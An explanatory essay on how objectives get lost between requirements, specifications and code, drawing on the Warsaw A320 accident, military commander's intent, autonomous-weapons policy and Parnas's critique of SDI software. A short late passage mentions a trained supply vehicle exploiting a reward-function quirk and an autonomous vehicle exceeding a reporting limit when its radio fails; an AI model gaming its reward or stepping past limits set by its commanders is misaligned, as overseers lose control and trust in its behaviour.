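# Specification and intent in safety-critical software: how military objectives are lost on the way to working code

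## From an objective to running code

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It controls airliner brakes, radiotherapy beams, and air-defence radars and launchers. The people who commission such a system rarely write the program. They state an aim, which others turn into requirements and then into a technical description. Programmers turn that description into code, and a crew uses the system in conditions that nobody fully foresaw. Some accidents are caused by coding errors. In others, the code follows the description exactly and people die anyway, because the description no longer matched the aim. Most of the terms for describing where the aim was lost come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for.

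In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) traced one aim from the public to the technician who writes the code. Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a congress of physicians on the prevention of nuclear war. In his example, the people want peace. The President thinks that means a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence means nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for control systems that monitor radar signals. The computer companies are asked for something that responds to six particular kinds of radar pattern, the engineers build amplifiers with certain circuit characteristics, and a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on one incoming wire. Smith asked whose intent matters if "correct" means doing what somebody intended. It could be the technician's,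 or it could be what people looking back after twenty years would say the whole chain should have intended. A program that does exactly what the technician intended may still be a disaster by the second standard.

### Wishes, facts and the machine

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, researchers then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave precise names to the steps of such a chain. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance as its teaching example. A small computer controls the turnstile and can lock or unlock its barrier. The computer receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, but none when somebody actually walks in.

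| Term | Meaning | At the turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the people who commission a system want to be true in the world | The zoo makes money from its visitors |
| Requirement | The objective restated as a condition on the world that the system must bring about | Nobody enters without paying, and anyone who has paid can enter |
| Domain assumption | A belief about the world on which the specification relies | Nobody can push a locked barrier, and every entry needs its own push |
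| Specification | What the machine must do, in terms of its inputs and outputs | Keep the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes |
| Implementation | The program that actually runs, with its arithmetic, timing and data | The code in the turnstile's computer |

Requirements and specifications look alike, and people often confuse them. Jackson and Zave distinguish them with three rules. A specification may mention only events that the machine shares with the world, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and its conditions may depend only on what has already happened. "Nobody enters without paying" breaks the first rule because the machine cannot detect an entry. "Make every visitor insert a coin" breaks the second because visitors decide whether to insert coins.

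The example also raises Smith's question on a small scale, because the requirement could be about a turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might reasonably recommend free entry or selling the land. Jackson and Zave have the developers choose the level explicitly by writing down which events in the world count. Everything above that level becomes somebody else's responsibility. This makes the engineering tractable, but nobody working below that level will notice if it was the wrong one to choose.

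Zave and Jackson then state a condition that a specification has to meet. Write K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The condition is

K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from K and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. By Zave's account, the framework that the two published in 1997 makes it possible to say exactly when the work on requirements is finished.

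Whether a program meets its requirement can depend heavily on K, as in the lift example in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997). The program must bring the car to a floor, but it can only switch a motor and read a sensor. K supplies two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification "switch off the motor when the sensor comes on" leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If wear in the machinery lets the car coast for 10 inches, it stops 1.75 inches too high, even though the program still meets its specification.

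R expresses a wish, and K states a fact or what somebody takes for a fact. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde divides K into domain properties, which hold because of natural laws, and domain hypotheses, which people adopt because they usually hold, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°". His running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the belief that this means the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to leave. But the air conditioner also raises the engine speed on a hot day, so the handbrake can release when the driver doesn't want to leave.

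Once K and S establish a requirement, that requirement can serve as a premise for a higher one, and so on up to the commissioning body's goal, with new assumptions added at each level. Read this way, Smith's chain has an assumption K at every link, and the technician with the two-volt wire cannot check any of them. These assumptions are that a strong defence brings peace, that nuclear weapons make a defence strong, and that six radar patterns cover the attacks that matter.

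### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994; transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, 1996) describes the landing second by second.

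An airliner slows down on the ground mainly with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise to destroy its lift and put weight on the wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward. Reverse thrust in flight is extremely dangerous, so designers want a lock on the reversers. In *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, Steve Easterbrook (2004) states the requirement roughly as follows: reverse thrust should be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time.

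No sensor detects "moving on the runway". The A320's computers inferred it from the landing gear, and the commission lists the conditions for each device once the pilots had selected it:

- The reversers deployed only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were under compression. Compressing one took a load of at least 6,300 kg.
- The spoilers extended if both shock absorbers were under compression, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots.
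- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked once the wheels on both main gears had spun up to 80 per cent of a reference speed.

For the reversers, the Zave-Jackson argument takes three lines:

- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if both shock absorbers are under compression.
- K: both shock absorbers are under compression if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

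Substitute K into S and R follows. The logic is impeccable, and for nine seconds at Warsaw K was false.

The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and had added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They met a tailwind, which raised their ground speed further. They banked to the right against a crosswind and touched down on the right gear alone, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which had no effect, and asked his colleague for help. Four seconds after touchdown the reverse thrust levers were at full, but the reversers did not respond either, and the crew could not override the lock. The spoilers and reversers began to move only when the left gear took weight, 1,525 metres along the runway. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more, because the wheels first had to spin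 up on the wet surface. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

Only half of K failed. The half that keeps the reversers shut in flight, "if the shock absorbers are under compression, the aircraft is on the runway", remained true. The pilots depend on the converse for braking, "if the aircraft is on the runway, the shock absorbers are under compression", and Clive Leyman (1996) explained why it failed in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. At 149 knots the wings were still lifting 49.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 59, which left about 9 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 6.3 tonnes each, or nearly 13 in total. Even with the wings perfectly level, it would have taken about four seconds after landing for enough weight to settle on the wheels.

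According to the commission's list, the condition for deploying the reversers did not use wheel speed. Excess speed and a one-sided touchdown did most to delay the reversers, while the water delayed the wheel brakes and lengthened the stop. Textbooks usually blame wheel rotation instead. Easterbrook's chapter describes the reversers as depending on pulses from turning wheels, and van Lamsweerde names the false assumption as "the plane wheels are turning iff the plane is moving on the runway" ("iff" means "if and only if"), which fails when tyres aquaplane, or ride up on a film of water. Leyman thinks the commission underrated aquaplaning, since his figures show very low friction along the whole ground roll, but the wheels' failure to spin is still not a full explanation.

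It is also not clear that the braking logic caused the crash. In Leyman's model the aircraft, as flown, needed 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop completely. If the only change had been logic that accepted one main gear plus the nose gear, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, it would have needed 2,745 metres and stayed on the runway, with at most about the length of a football pitch to spare. But with the original logic, it would have needed 2,225 metres if it had landed at the limits of speed and tailwind in Lufthansa's manual, or around 2,350 if its tyres had gripped. The commission put the crew's decisions first and the design features second. Leyman saw no benefit in singling out one cause, and these numbers seem to support him.

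His analysis found that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's own manual let pilots add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left a margin of 3, in winds that might reach 30 knots. K therefore held within a certain envelope, and Lufthansa's manual had moved normal operations almost to its edge. The crews were poorly placed to know this. When Peter Ladkin rewrote the flight manual's description of the A320 braking system in a formal notation, he found ambiguities and gaps.

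Van Lamsweerde describes a technique called obstacle analysis that aims to catch such false assumptions beforehand. The analyst negates each questionable assumption and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. Here the negation is "the aircraft is on the runway and a shock absorber is not under compression", and a fast, light touchdown on one wheel is an easy example to think of. But the search has no natural end. Easterbrook imagines mice that stow away in the wheel bays and use the wheels for exercise during the flight. Somebody has to judge which possible exceptions deserve a change to the specification, and that judgement can also be wrong.

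### Fourteen equals one times fourteen

Meaning can be lost through a false belief about runways. Smith's best-known example, which involves no runway, weather or machinery, shows another way.

Suppose a programmer wants software that factors numbers. The specification requires the program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds two that work, then proves mathematically that it meets the specification. The programmer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. It will return 1 and the number itself for every input. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to specify that the factors must be other than 1 and C.

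The obvious repair is to add that neither A nor B may equal 1. The program can then answer −1 and −14, which satisfies the new specification but is just as useless. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 fixes the result for 14, but makes the specification impossible to satisfy for 13, which is prime. Each repair is easy once somebody has seen the wrong output, but foreseeing that output is hard. The problem has persisted since 1985. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* describes a formally proved program for padding text that prints too few dashes in front of certain Hebrew characters.

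Smith argues that the proof showed only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree with each other. The program gives the steps for doing something and the specification describes the required result, but people wrote both in terms of the same simplified model of the problem. When the two disagree, the specification may be the one that is wrong, and in practice people adjust both until they match. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call it correctness.

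He drew three boxes, with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Proofs deal with the link between computer and model. He argued that there was no theory of the link between model and world, and that systems commonly failed there. Simulation helps less than one would hope, because it also runs on a model, often one with the same omissions. Nancy Leveson, an authority on software accidents, goes further in a later column that egdaylight quotes, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

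Smith still saw value in proofs, because trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model completely and exposes many simple mistakes. Jackson's framework also softens Smith's point a little. Logic cannot show that K is true, but if the engineers write K down, they can use logic to show that the specification suffices provided K is true, and pilots, meteorologists and maintenance crews can read K and dispute it.

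### Four checks, and two words for going wrong

Easterbrook turns all this into four questions that one can ask about any system:

1. Does the program satisfy its specification?
2. Does the specification satisfy the requirements, if the domain assumptions hold?
3. Did anyone miss or misunderstand a requirement?
4. Did anyone miss or misunderstand a fact about the domain?

The first question can be entirely objective, and engineers increasingly answer it with automated tools. The second is also a matter of logic once everything is on paper, but engineers seldom write requirements and assumptions precisely enough to automate the answer, so they work it out by hand, if at all. The last two are always partly matters of opinion, because two competent people can disagree about what the customer needs or how aircraft behave on wet runways.

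In the usage closest to Smith's distinction, verification is the first check, that the implementation meets the specification. Validation is everything else needed to show that a system meeting its specification serves the objective. (Easterbrook counts the second question as verification.) The factoring program and the A320's braking logic both passed verification, but the program failed on the third question and the braking logic on the fourth. More testing against the specification would have exposed neither fault, because both programs behaved as specified.

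A defect is a fault in a program or a specification, while a failure occurs when the system does not do what is needed. A defect can be harmless for years until particular conditions occur, and the aircraft that crashed at Warsaw had already made about 6,700 flights. A system can also fail when its program has no defect. O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements* says of Warsaw, "The software worked, but the system failed." The fault was in the specification, which had left out a rare situation, so counting bugs in the code would not have revealed it.

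### Why some systems cannot wait for the bug report

Weak specifications are tolerable in most software because faults can be fixed after release. Smith mentions that General Electric hoped to prove the programs in its washing machines free of bugs, because a single serious bug could wipe out the profit margin. Even then, the company could recall the machines and repair the program. With safety-critical systems, recovering this way is slow, expensive or impossible.

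Time is the first difficulty. At Warsaw, the aircraft reached the end of the runway 31 seconds after a wheel first touched down. The lock lasted for nine of those seconds, and two experienced pilots could do nothing about it. When the rising moon set off a missile warning at an American early-warning station in 1960, officers had time to confer and disbelieve it. The launch systems under discussion in 1985 would have decided within seconds. Smith did not think that giving a person the same few seconds would help much, since people also reason from partial models and need time to notice that the model does not fit.

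Unlike a wrong entry in an account, the effects also cannot be undone. Once a missile is in flight or an aircraft has run past the end of the runway, engineers can only correct the next system.

It therefore matters a great deal whether there will be another chance to apply what a failure teaches. Smith observes that people accept most programs because the programs have run reliably in real use for a good while, and that people expect some failures along the way. Civil aviation works like this, though some of the failures kill people. Leyman heard informally that after the Warsaw accident Lufthansa advised its crews to use less flap in extreme weather, which reduces the aircraft's tendency to float, and that Airbus changed the logic so that some of the lift disappears immediately on touchdown. A defence against a full-scale nuclear attack would have no such trial period, because its first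 real test would be the attack it had to stop. Smith's one practical proposal was that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

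## Commander's intent: what survives between people, and what a machine-readable order keeps

Armies have long prepared for unforeseen conditions by having commanders tell subordinates what a task is for, so that they can choose a different task if the plan breaks down. The US Army calls this statement of purpose the commander's intent. It is an attempt to pass the objective down a chain like Smith's, to people who would otherwise receive only a task.

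Here is a short made-up order:

> B Company will seize the road bridge by 0600 and hold it until 1800. Purpose: to get the relief column across the river today. End state: the column is on the east bank and able to keep moving.

In the Zave-Jackson argument, the purpose is the requirement R, and seizing and holding the bridge is the specification S. The domain assumptions K include the belief that the bridge will still be standing at 0600. If the defenders blow it up at 0500, K is false and the task is impossible. A captain who knows the purpose, and not only the task, can then look for a ford instead of just reporting failure.

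### Purpose in doctrine and in practice

The need for this kind of initiative grew from the eighteenth century onwards. As Ryan explains in *Initiative and Intent*, a US Army monograph, fighting became faster and more dispersed, and commanders had to leave more decisions to their subordinates. In response to its experience of Napoleon, the Prussian army developed *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type orders, which state the intended result and leave the method to the subordinate.

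*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, a 2000 article by Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck, describes this as more a social norm than a procedure. German leaders knowingly gave up some control so that their subordinates would act without waiting for orders. They could do this because they knew those subordinates personally and each side trusted the other.

The US Army wrote commander's intent into its doctrine in 1982, partly because the failed hostage rescue in Iran had shown that commanders on the scene needed more authority. Its 1993 field manual called for a concise statement of purpose and end state that people two levels down could understand. The statement was to guide them "even when the plan and concept no longer apply". A later Army publication, quoted in From the Green Notebook's *Commanders As Communicators* (2017), put it more briefly, saying that intent "succinctly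 describes what constitutes success for the operation". Shattuck criticized the 1993 version for covering the format of the statement but leaving out trust.

Officers did not always manage the format either. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Army trainers watching company commanders complained that the statements were too long, and Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that the intent was becoming hard to distinguish from the plan itself. Shattuck reprints one brigade commander's statement that consists mostly of instructions to individual units. When a puzzled battalion commander later asked what his mission was, the brigade commander replied, with some irritation, that if he got it wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this reply stated the intent much more clearly than the written version.

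Freedom also has a drawback, because units may fail to coordinate with each other. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan could point a unit towards the Suez Canal, give it 48 hours and tell it not to ask for more men or vehicles. Once, an entire brigade looked on while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later admitted that he had coordinated his brigades too little.

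### Eleven matches in thirty-two

Shattuck's article also reports an experiment on how much of a commander's intent reaches subordinates. Four active-duty battalions took part: two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They knew only that the exercise was practice in developing orders.

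An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had easily completed the task and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide them in both situations. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then said what they would do, and he judged whether their answers matched his expectations.

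Four company commanders in each of four battalions responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53 per cent. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the right action by luck. In three more, the decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted them because his subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 matches in 32 episodes, or 34 per cent.

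People tend to remember the lower figure, which is the harsher reading. The recount only removed matches, and a commander who accepts a different solution in the spirit of the order is arguably using mission-type orders as the Prussians meant them. The sample is also small, with four commanders setting the standard. Still, these officers belonged to one army, were trained in the same doctrine, and had a week to study the order without being under fire. Even by the more generous count, nearly half their decisions did not match. Time under the same commander, from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

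The company commanders who matched had generally gone back to the intent statement, worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who missed generally did not mention the statement at all. Some ignored information in the report about the enemy, and one proposed a move there was no time to make. Others would not act until they knew more. Some held to their assigned mission even when an event elsewhere on the battlefield endangered the larger aim. In a few cases the two officers defined a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently.

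Intent statements are difficult to apply partly because subordinates need them only when the battle departs from the plan. By then the circumstances in which the commander wrote the statement have changed, so the subordinate has to work out what the commander would want now. Shattuck proposed turning the experiment into routine training by filming the commander and the subordinates as they reason aloud about the same three to five unexpected events, then comparing their reasoning as well as their answers. In software terms, this training would validate an order before anybody has to rely on it.

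### The order as a set of fields

A computer needs an order in a more regular form than a paragraph of English. Battle management languages supply one. The best known is the Coalition Battle Management Language, or C-BML, a standard format in which command systems, simulations and robots can exchange orders and reports. It is organised around five questions: who, what, where, when and why. The sample order might come out like this, with the relief column entered under an invented unit number:

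| Field | Encoded value | What a captain could also take from the English |
|---|---|---|
| Who | B Company | A better-placed neighbour could do it instead |
| What | Seize, then hold | Holding is useless if the bridge can no longer bear trucks |
| Where | Map coordinates of the road bridge | Any crossing that takes trucks will do |
| When | Seize by 0600, hold until 1800 | The job is over once the column is across |
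| Why | Enables the crossing by Unit 417 | Somebody beyond the river is waiting for relief |

A machine-readable order has advantages. It specifies which bridge is meant and whose clock to use, and "delay" has one meaning if both sides use the same dictionary. Software can check the order for missing fields and for two units sent to the same place.

Whether it also carries the intent depends mostly on the last row and on what the receiving program does with it. If the bridge is gone at 0500, a program that uses only the first four fields can report that the task is impossible. A program that also uses the "why" field can search for other ways to enable the crossing, and it will find the ford if the map data list the ford as passable for trucks. If the column has crossed by noon, the company must still stay at the bridge for another six hours under the "when" field, unless the person who encoded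 the order made the crossing an end condition. These are roughly the two kinds of event in Shattuck's experiment, and a careful encoder can provide for both.

A harder case would be if the town that the column was going to relieve surrendered during the morning. The word "relief" told the captain that there was a town to reach, but the encoding replaced that word with a unit number, and no field mentions a town. A captain who meets the garrison's survivors walking west across the bridge has good reason to call headquarters before losing anybody else. In the program's data, the bridge is intact, the time window is valid and the column is still on its way, so the order still appears sound.

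Newer encodings represent more. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) names two. JSwarm is a compact language for guiding groups of robots, with a structure borrowed from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. Onto4MAT is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, which can represent roles, effects, constraints and the justifications for decisions. Either could include the town if somebody knew beforehand that it mattered.

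### An evacuation with a five per cent limit

Hepworth and colleagues want to go beyond better vocabularies and give machines Prussian-style orders. They propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons that they define broadly as direct oversight by a human operator who can intervene. Such oversight needs a working radio link and enough time, and an enemy will try to take away both. Under meaningful human command, the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the conditions for reporting back, and the machine chooses its actions within them. Hepworth and colleagues write that, for this to work, the machine needs an encoding of the available actions, the constraints and the intent.

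In their fictional example, a soldier needs immediate surgery, but anti-aircraft threats rule out evacuation by air. The commander verbally orders a driverless ground vehicle to evacuate the soldier, and the vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one and prioritises concealment over speed. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

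Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the notification finally arrives.

The story makes a fair case for delegation. With the link dead, a vehicle that had to wait for permission would sit in the woods with a dying soldier on board. But the test is easier than it looks, because the software had a mode for lost communications that gave it more freedom. Its designers had foreseen this kind of event even though the commander's order had not covered it. The order is also ambiguous. As worded, the 5 per cent figure triggers a report, but Hepworth and colleagues also treat it as a limit on the vehicle's authority and describe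 the detour as originally unapproved. Two careful programmers could encode that sentence differently, so that one vehicle would take the detour and the other would stop at the tree.

It is easy to think of an event that the encoding doesn't cover. Suppose that shelling has forced the field hospital to move, and that the vehicle meets its ambulances coming the other way. Travel time, exposure and battery charge are all within bounds. A human driver would wonder why all the hospital's ambulances were leaving and would flag one down. Software that classifies the ambulances as traffic would stay within its bounds and deliver the soldier to a site with no hospital. The designers could add a rule that the hospital must confirm it is open, but only after somebody had thought of the event, as with the repairs to Smith's factoring program.

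Hepworth and colleagues use the evacuation story to revise Robert Bunker's earlier assessment of which principles of command apply to machines, changing his answer for commander's intent from "yes and no" to "yes". The story cannot support that change, because they also wrote the commander's approval. They are more cautious when discussing future work, where they note that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". The ability they describe was also ahead of what armies had fielded. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that nobody had yet fielded a system that takes a goal and works out everything else for itself, though Russia's V2U drone came closest.

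### Consistency and judgement

The usual argument for machines is that they stay within their limits. Fear, fatigue or anger will not make a program cross a correctly coded boundary, and it applies the 5 per cent rule the same way on every trip. Software is good at avoiding several of the mistakes in Shattuck's experiment, such as overlooking a reported enemy unit or planning a move that takes longer than the time available.

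The usual argument for relying on people is that they can notice when an order no longer makes sense. They know things the order doesn't state, such as what hospitals are for and why columns cross rivers. Shattuck's results support this only in part. Some of his officers used the intent to find a new course of action, but others kept to the assigned task while the larger plan failed, which is what people fear a machine would do. The experiment shows that people can act on the intent when an order stops making sense, but also that an army should not count on any particular person to do so.

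The fair comparison is therefore with the captains an army actually has. Somebody could run that comparison with Shattuck's method, which needs only an order, an unexpected event and a commander who says what he or she would want, so the subordinate could be a program. A large language model takes ordinary English as input, so it could receive the order in the same words as the company commanders and have its answers scored in the same way.

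Using the English directly would avoid the losses in the table, since nobody would have to turn "relief column" into a unit number, but it would make the system harder to verify. A set of fields and limits is a specification that engineers can check a program against. If they have only a paragraph of English and the commander's unspoken wishes, they have much less to check against, and have to rely on trying the system in many situations and judging the results. Good behaviour in those trials doesn't prove that a system is pursuing the purpose in the order, and this is even harder to establish for agents trained on a score. Hepworth and colleagues give the mild example of a supply vehicle that trails the platoon sergeant everywhere, which the soldiers might take for loyalty. It does this because of a quirk in the reward function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training.

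### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense sets out American policy on these questions in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), in a draft dated 3 November, still took the American definition from the directive's text of 25 January 2023. The requirements below come from the same text.

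It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The system doesn't have to understand anything. Britain's Ministry of Defence once used a much stricter definition, which covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and this allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition covered hardly anything and seemed designed for that political purpose. Britain has since softened its definition.

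The directive's best-known rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise that judgement in advance, when deciding where, when and against what to switch the system on. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot, and a general requirement to do so would contradict the definition of an autonomous weapon.

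Before that point, developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the system realistically. The results must give sufficient confidence that it will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. This standard requires more than meeting a specification. At Warsaw it would have led developers to ask the right question, about fast landings on one wheel in the rain, although testers can only recreate conditions that somebody has thought of.

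The directive provides a fallback for the remainder. A system must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This is stricter than the evacuation vehicle's programming, which gave the vehicle more freedom when the radio failed. The difference is reasonable. The vehicle is unarmed, so the directive does not apply to it, and stopping in the woods could kill a patient, whereas holding fire is often the safer default for a weapon. The fallback has the same weakness as the encoded order, though. It takes effect only if the system can detect that it has left its limits, and an attack on a wrongly identified target can satisfy every limit on time and place.

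Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The directive exempts several categories, including systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects, not people. CSIS sees a larger gap in how people apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, when the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets may be what selects the target. It wants the revised directive to cover that software explicitly.

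A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what officials approved. That rule suits equipment that changes every few years, but armies want to retrain learned models on new data from the current battlefield. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the training data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development instead of starting at the end. Even then, somebody would have to decide after each round of retraining whether the new model differs substantially from the approved one.

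## The Strategic Defense Initiative: a goal without a trustworthy specification

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to find a way to defend against Soviet missiles with sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit. In 1985 one of the government's advisers concluded that nobody could turn Reagan's objective into a trustworthy specification.

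The adviser was David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. The Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) had asked him and eight others to advise on the computing. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that the work paid $1,000 a day and that Parnas reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting. He resigned on 28 June. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he sent with his resignation letter. He did not object to weapons research in general and kept his consultancy with the Navy.

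### Eight functions and an opponent

Parnas began by listing what the software would have to do to satisfy Reagan's request:

1. Warn of an attack quickly and reliably.
2. Determine where the attack came from.
3. Determine its likely targets.
4. Calculate the missiles' trajectories.
5. Coordinate interception in all three phases of flight, assigning targets to particular sensors and weapons.
6. Tell warheads from decoys.
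7. Control each weapon in detail.
8. Judge whether each shot destroyed its target.

The three phases of a ballistic missile's flight are boost, when its engines burn for a few minutes; midcourse, when its warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes; and terminal, when they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

Every function on the list relies on beliefs about Soviet missiles. Telling warheads from decoys shows this most plainly, and the Zave-Jackson argument for it might run as follows:

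- R: the defence shoots at every warhead and wastes no shots on decoys.
- S: shoot at every object whose radar and infrared readings match those of a warhead.
- K: every warhead gives those readings, and nothing else does.

*Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026) describes several ways to make K false. An attacker can release dozens of decoys that look like warheads, or disguise the real warhead by putting it inside a balloon. At Warsaw, K was false because of the wind and the crew's speed on one approach, whereas a missile defence faces an opponent who wants to make K false and can wait until the day of the battle to do so.

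Fire-control software has to be based on assumptions about the enemy's weapons. Parnas pointed out that programmers use these assumptions to choose how to recognise a target, how often to take measurements and how to filter out noise. He expected "subtle but fatal errors" if programmers didn't know what the weapons would be like, or knew that the enemy could change them at the last moment.

The designers could not be sure of their own equipment either. An attacker would try to destroy satellites and jam radio links, so nobody could know beforehand which computers would still be working or how they would be connected. Parnas had seen software keep working after parts of a system failed only when past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and unrelated, there was spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear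 attack. The programs would also have to meet strict deadlines. Engineers usually do this by planning for a worst case worked out in advance, but here the number of targets would be unknown.

### Vast numbers of states and no continuity

Even a program based on a perfect description of the enemy would need testing, and Parnas thought software was much harder to test than other engineering products.

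If a bridge holds a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry, it will hold a 15-tonne lorry. Nobody has to test every weight, because the mathematics that describes the bridge is continuous. As long as engineers keep the parts within their normal range, a small change in the load causes only a small change in the strain.

Programs are not continuous in this way. A program that correctly tracks 10 objects and 20 objects may still fail with 17 if they happen to fill a table while another part of the program is reading it. An input just above a threshold can make the program run completely different code from an input just below it. Passing two tests is therefore weak evidence that the program will work in the cases between them.

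Programs have far too many states for testers to try them all. A state is one combination of all the values a program holds at a given moment. A program that keeps only 100 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take around 40 trillion years. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but they consist largely of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one copy exhaustively. Software contains little such repetition. Dividing it into small modules lets programmers understand each module, but the modules still interact in surprising ways.

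Yet people use large programs every day. Parnas explained this by calling programming "a trial and error craft". Companies release software once the rate of new errors found is low enough for managers to accept, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain. Armed forces do the same. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

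Engineers could not have developed SDI's software by trial and error. No realistic test was possible before the first attack, and the war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time to find and correct a fault. Engineers can test a continuous system on a small scale and extrapolate, and they can gradually repair a discontinuous system that is in daily use. SDI's software would have been discontinuous and not in daily use, so neither method would have worked. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

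### The missing specification

Parnas examined the remedies that others were proposing, including mathematical proof. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed neatly defined mathematical tasks. He also objected that, regardless of program size, SDI had no specification to prove a program against. If somebody wrote one, Smith's objection to proofs would apply to it.

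Automatic programming, in which a computer turns a specification into a program, had the same weakness. Parnas thought its promoters exaggerated, and added that it would be "no help at all" without the information needed to write a trustworthy specification.

At the time, artificial intelligence often meant programs that applied rules of thumb gathered from human experts. Parnas distrusted these programs because their authors added a rule whenever a case went wrong, until nobody could predict what the program would do. He also questioned whether such experts existed for missile defense, because he doubted that any human could look at objects flying through space and reliably pick out the warheads.

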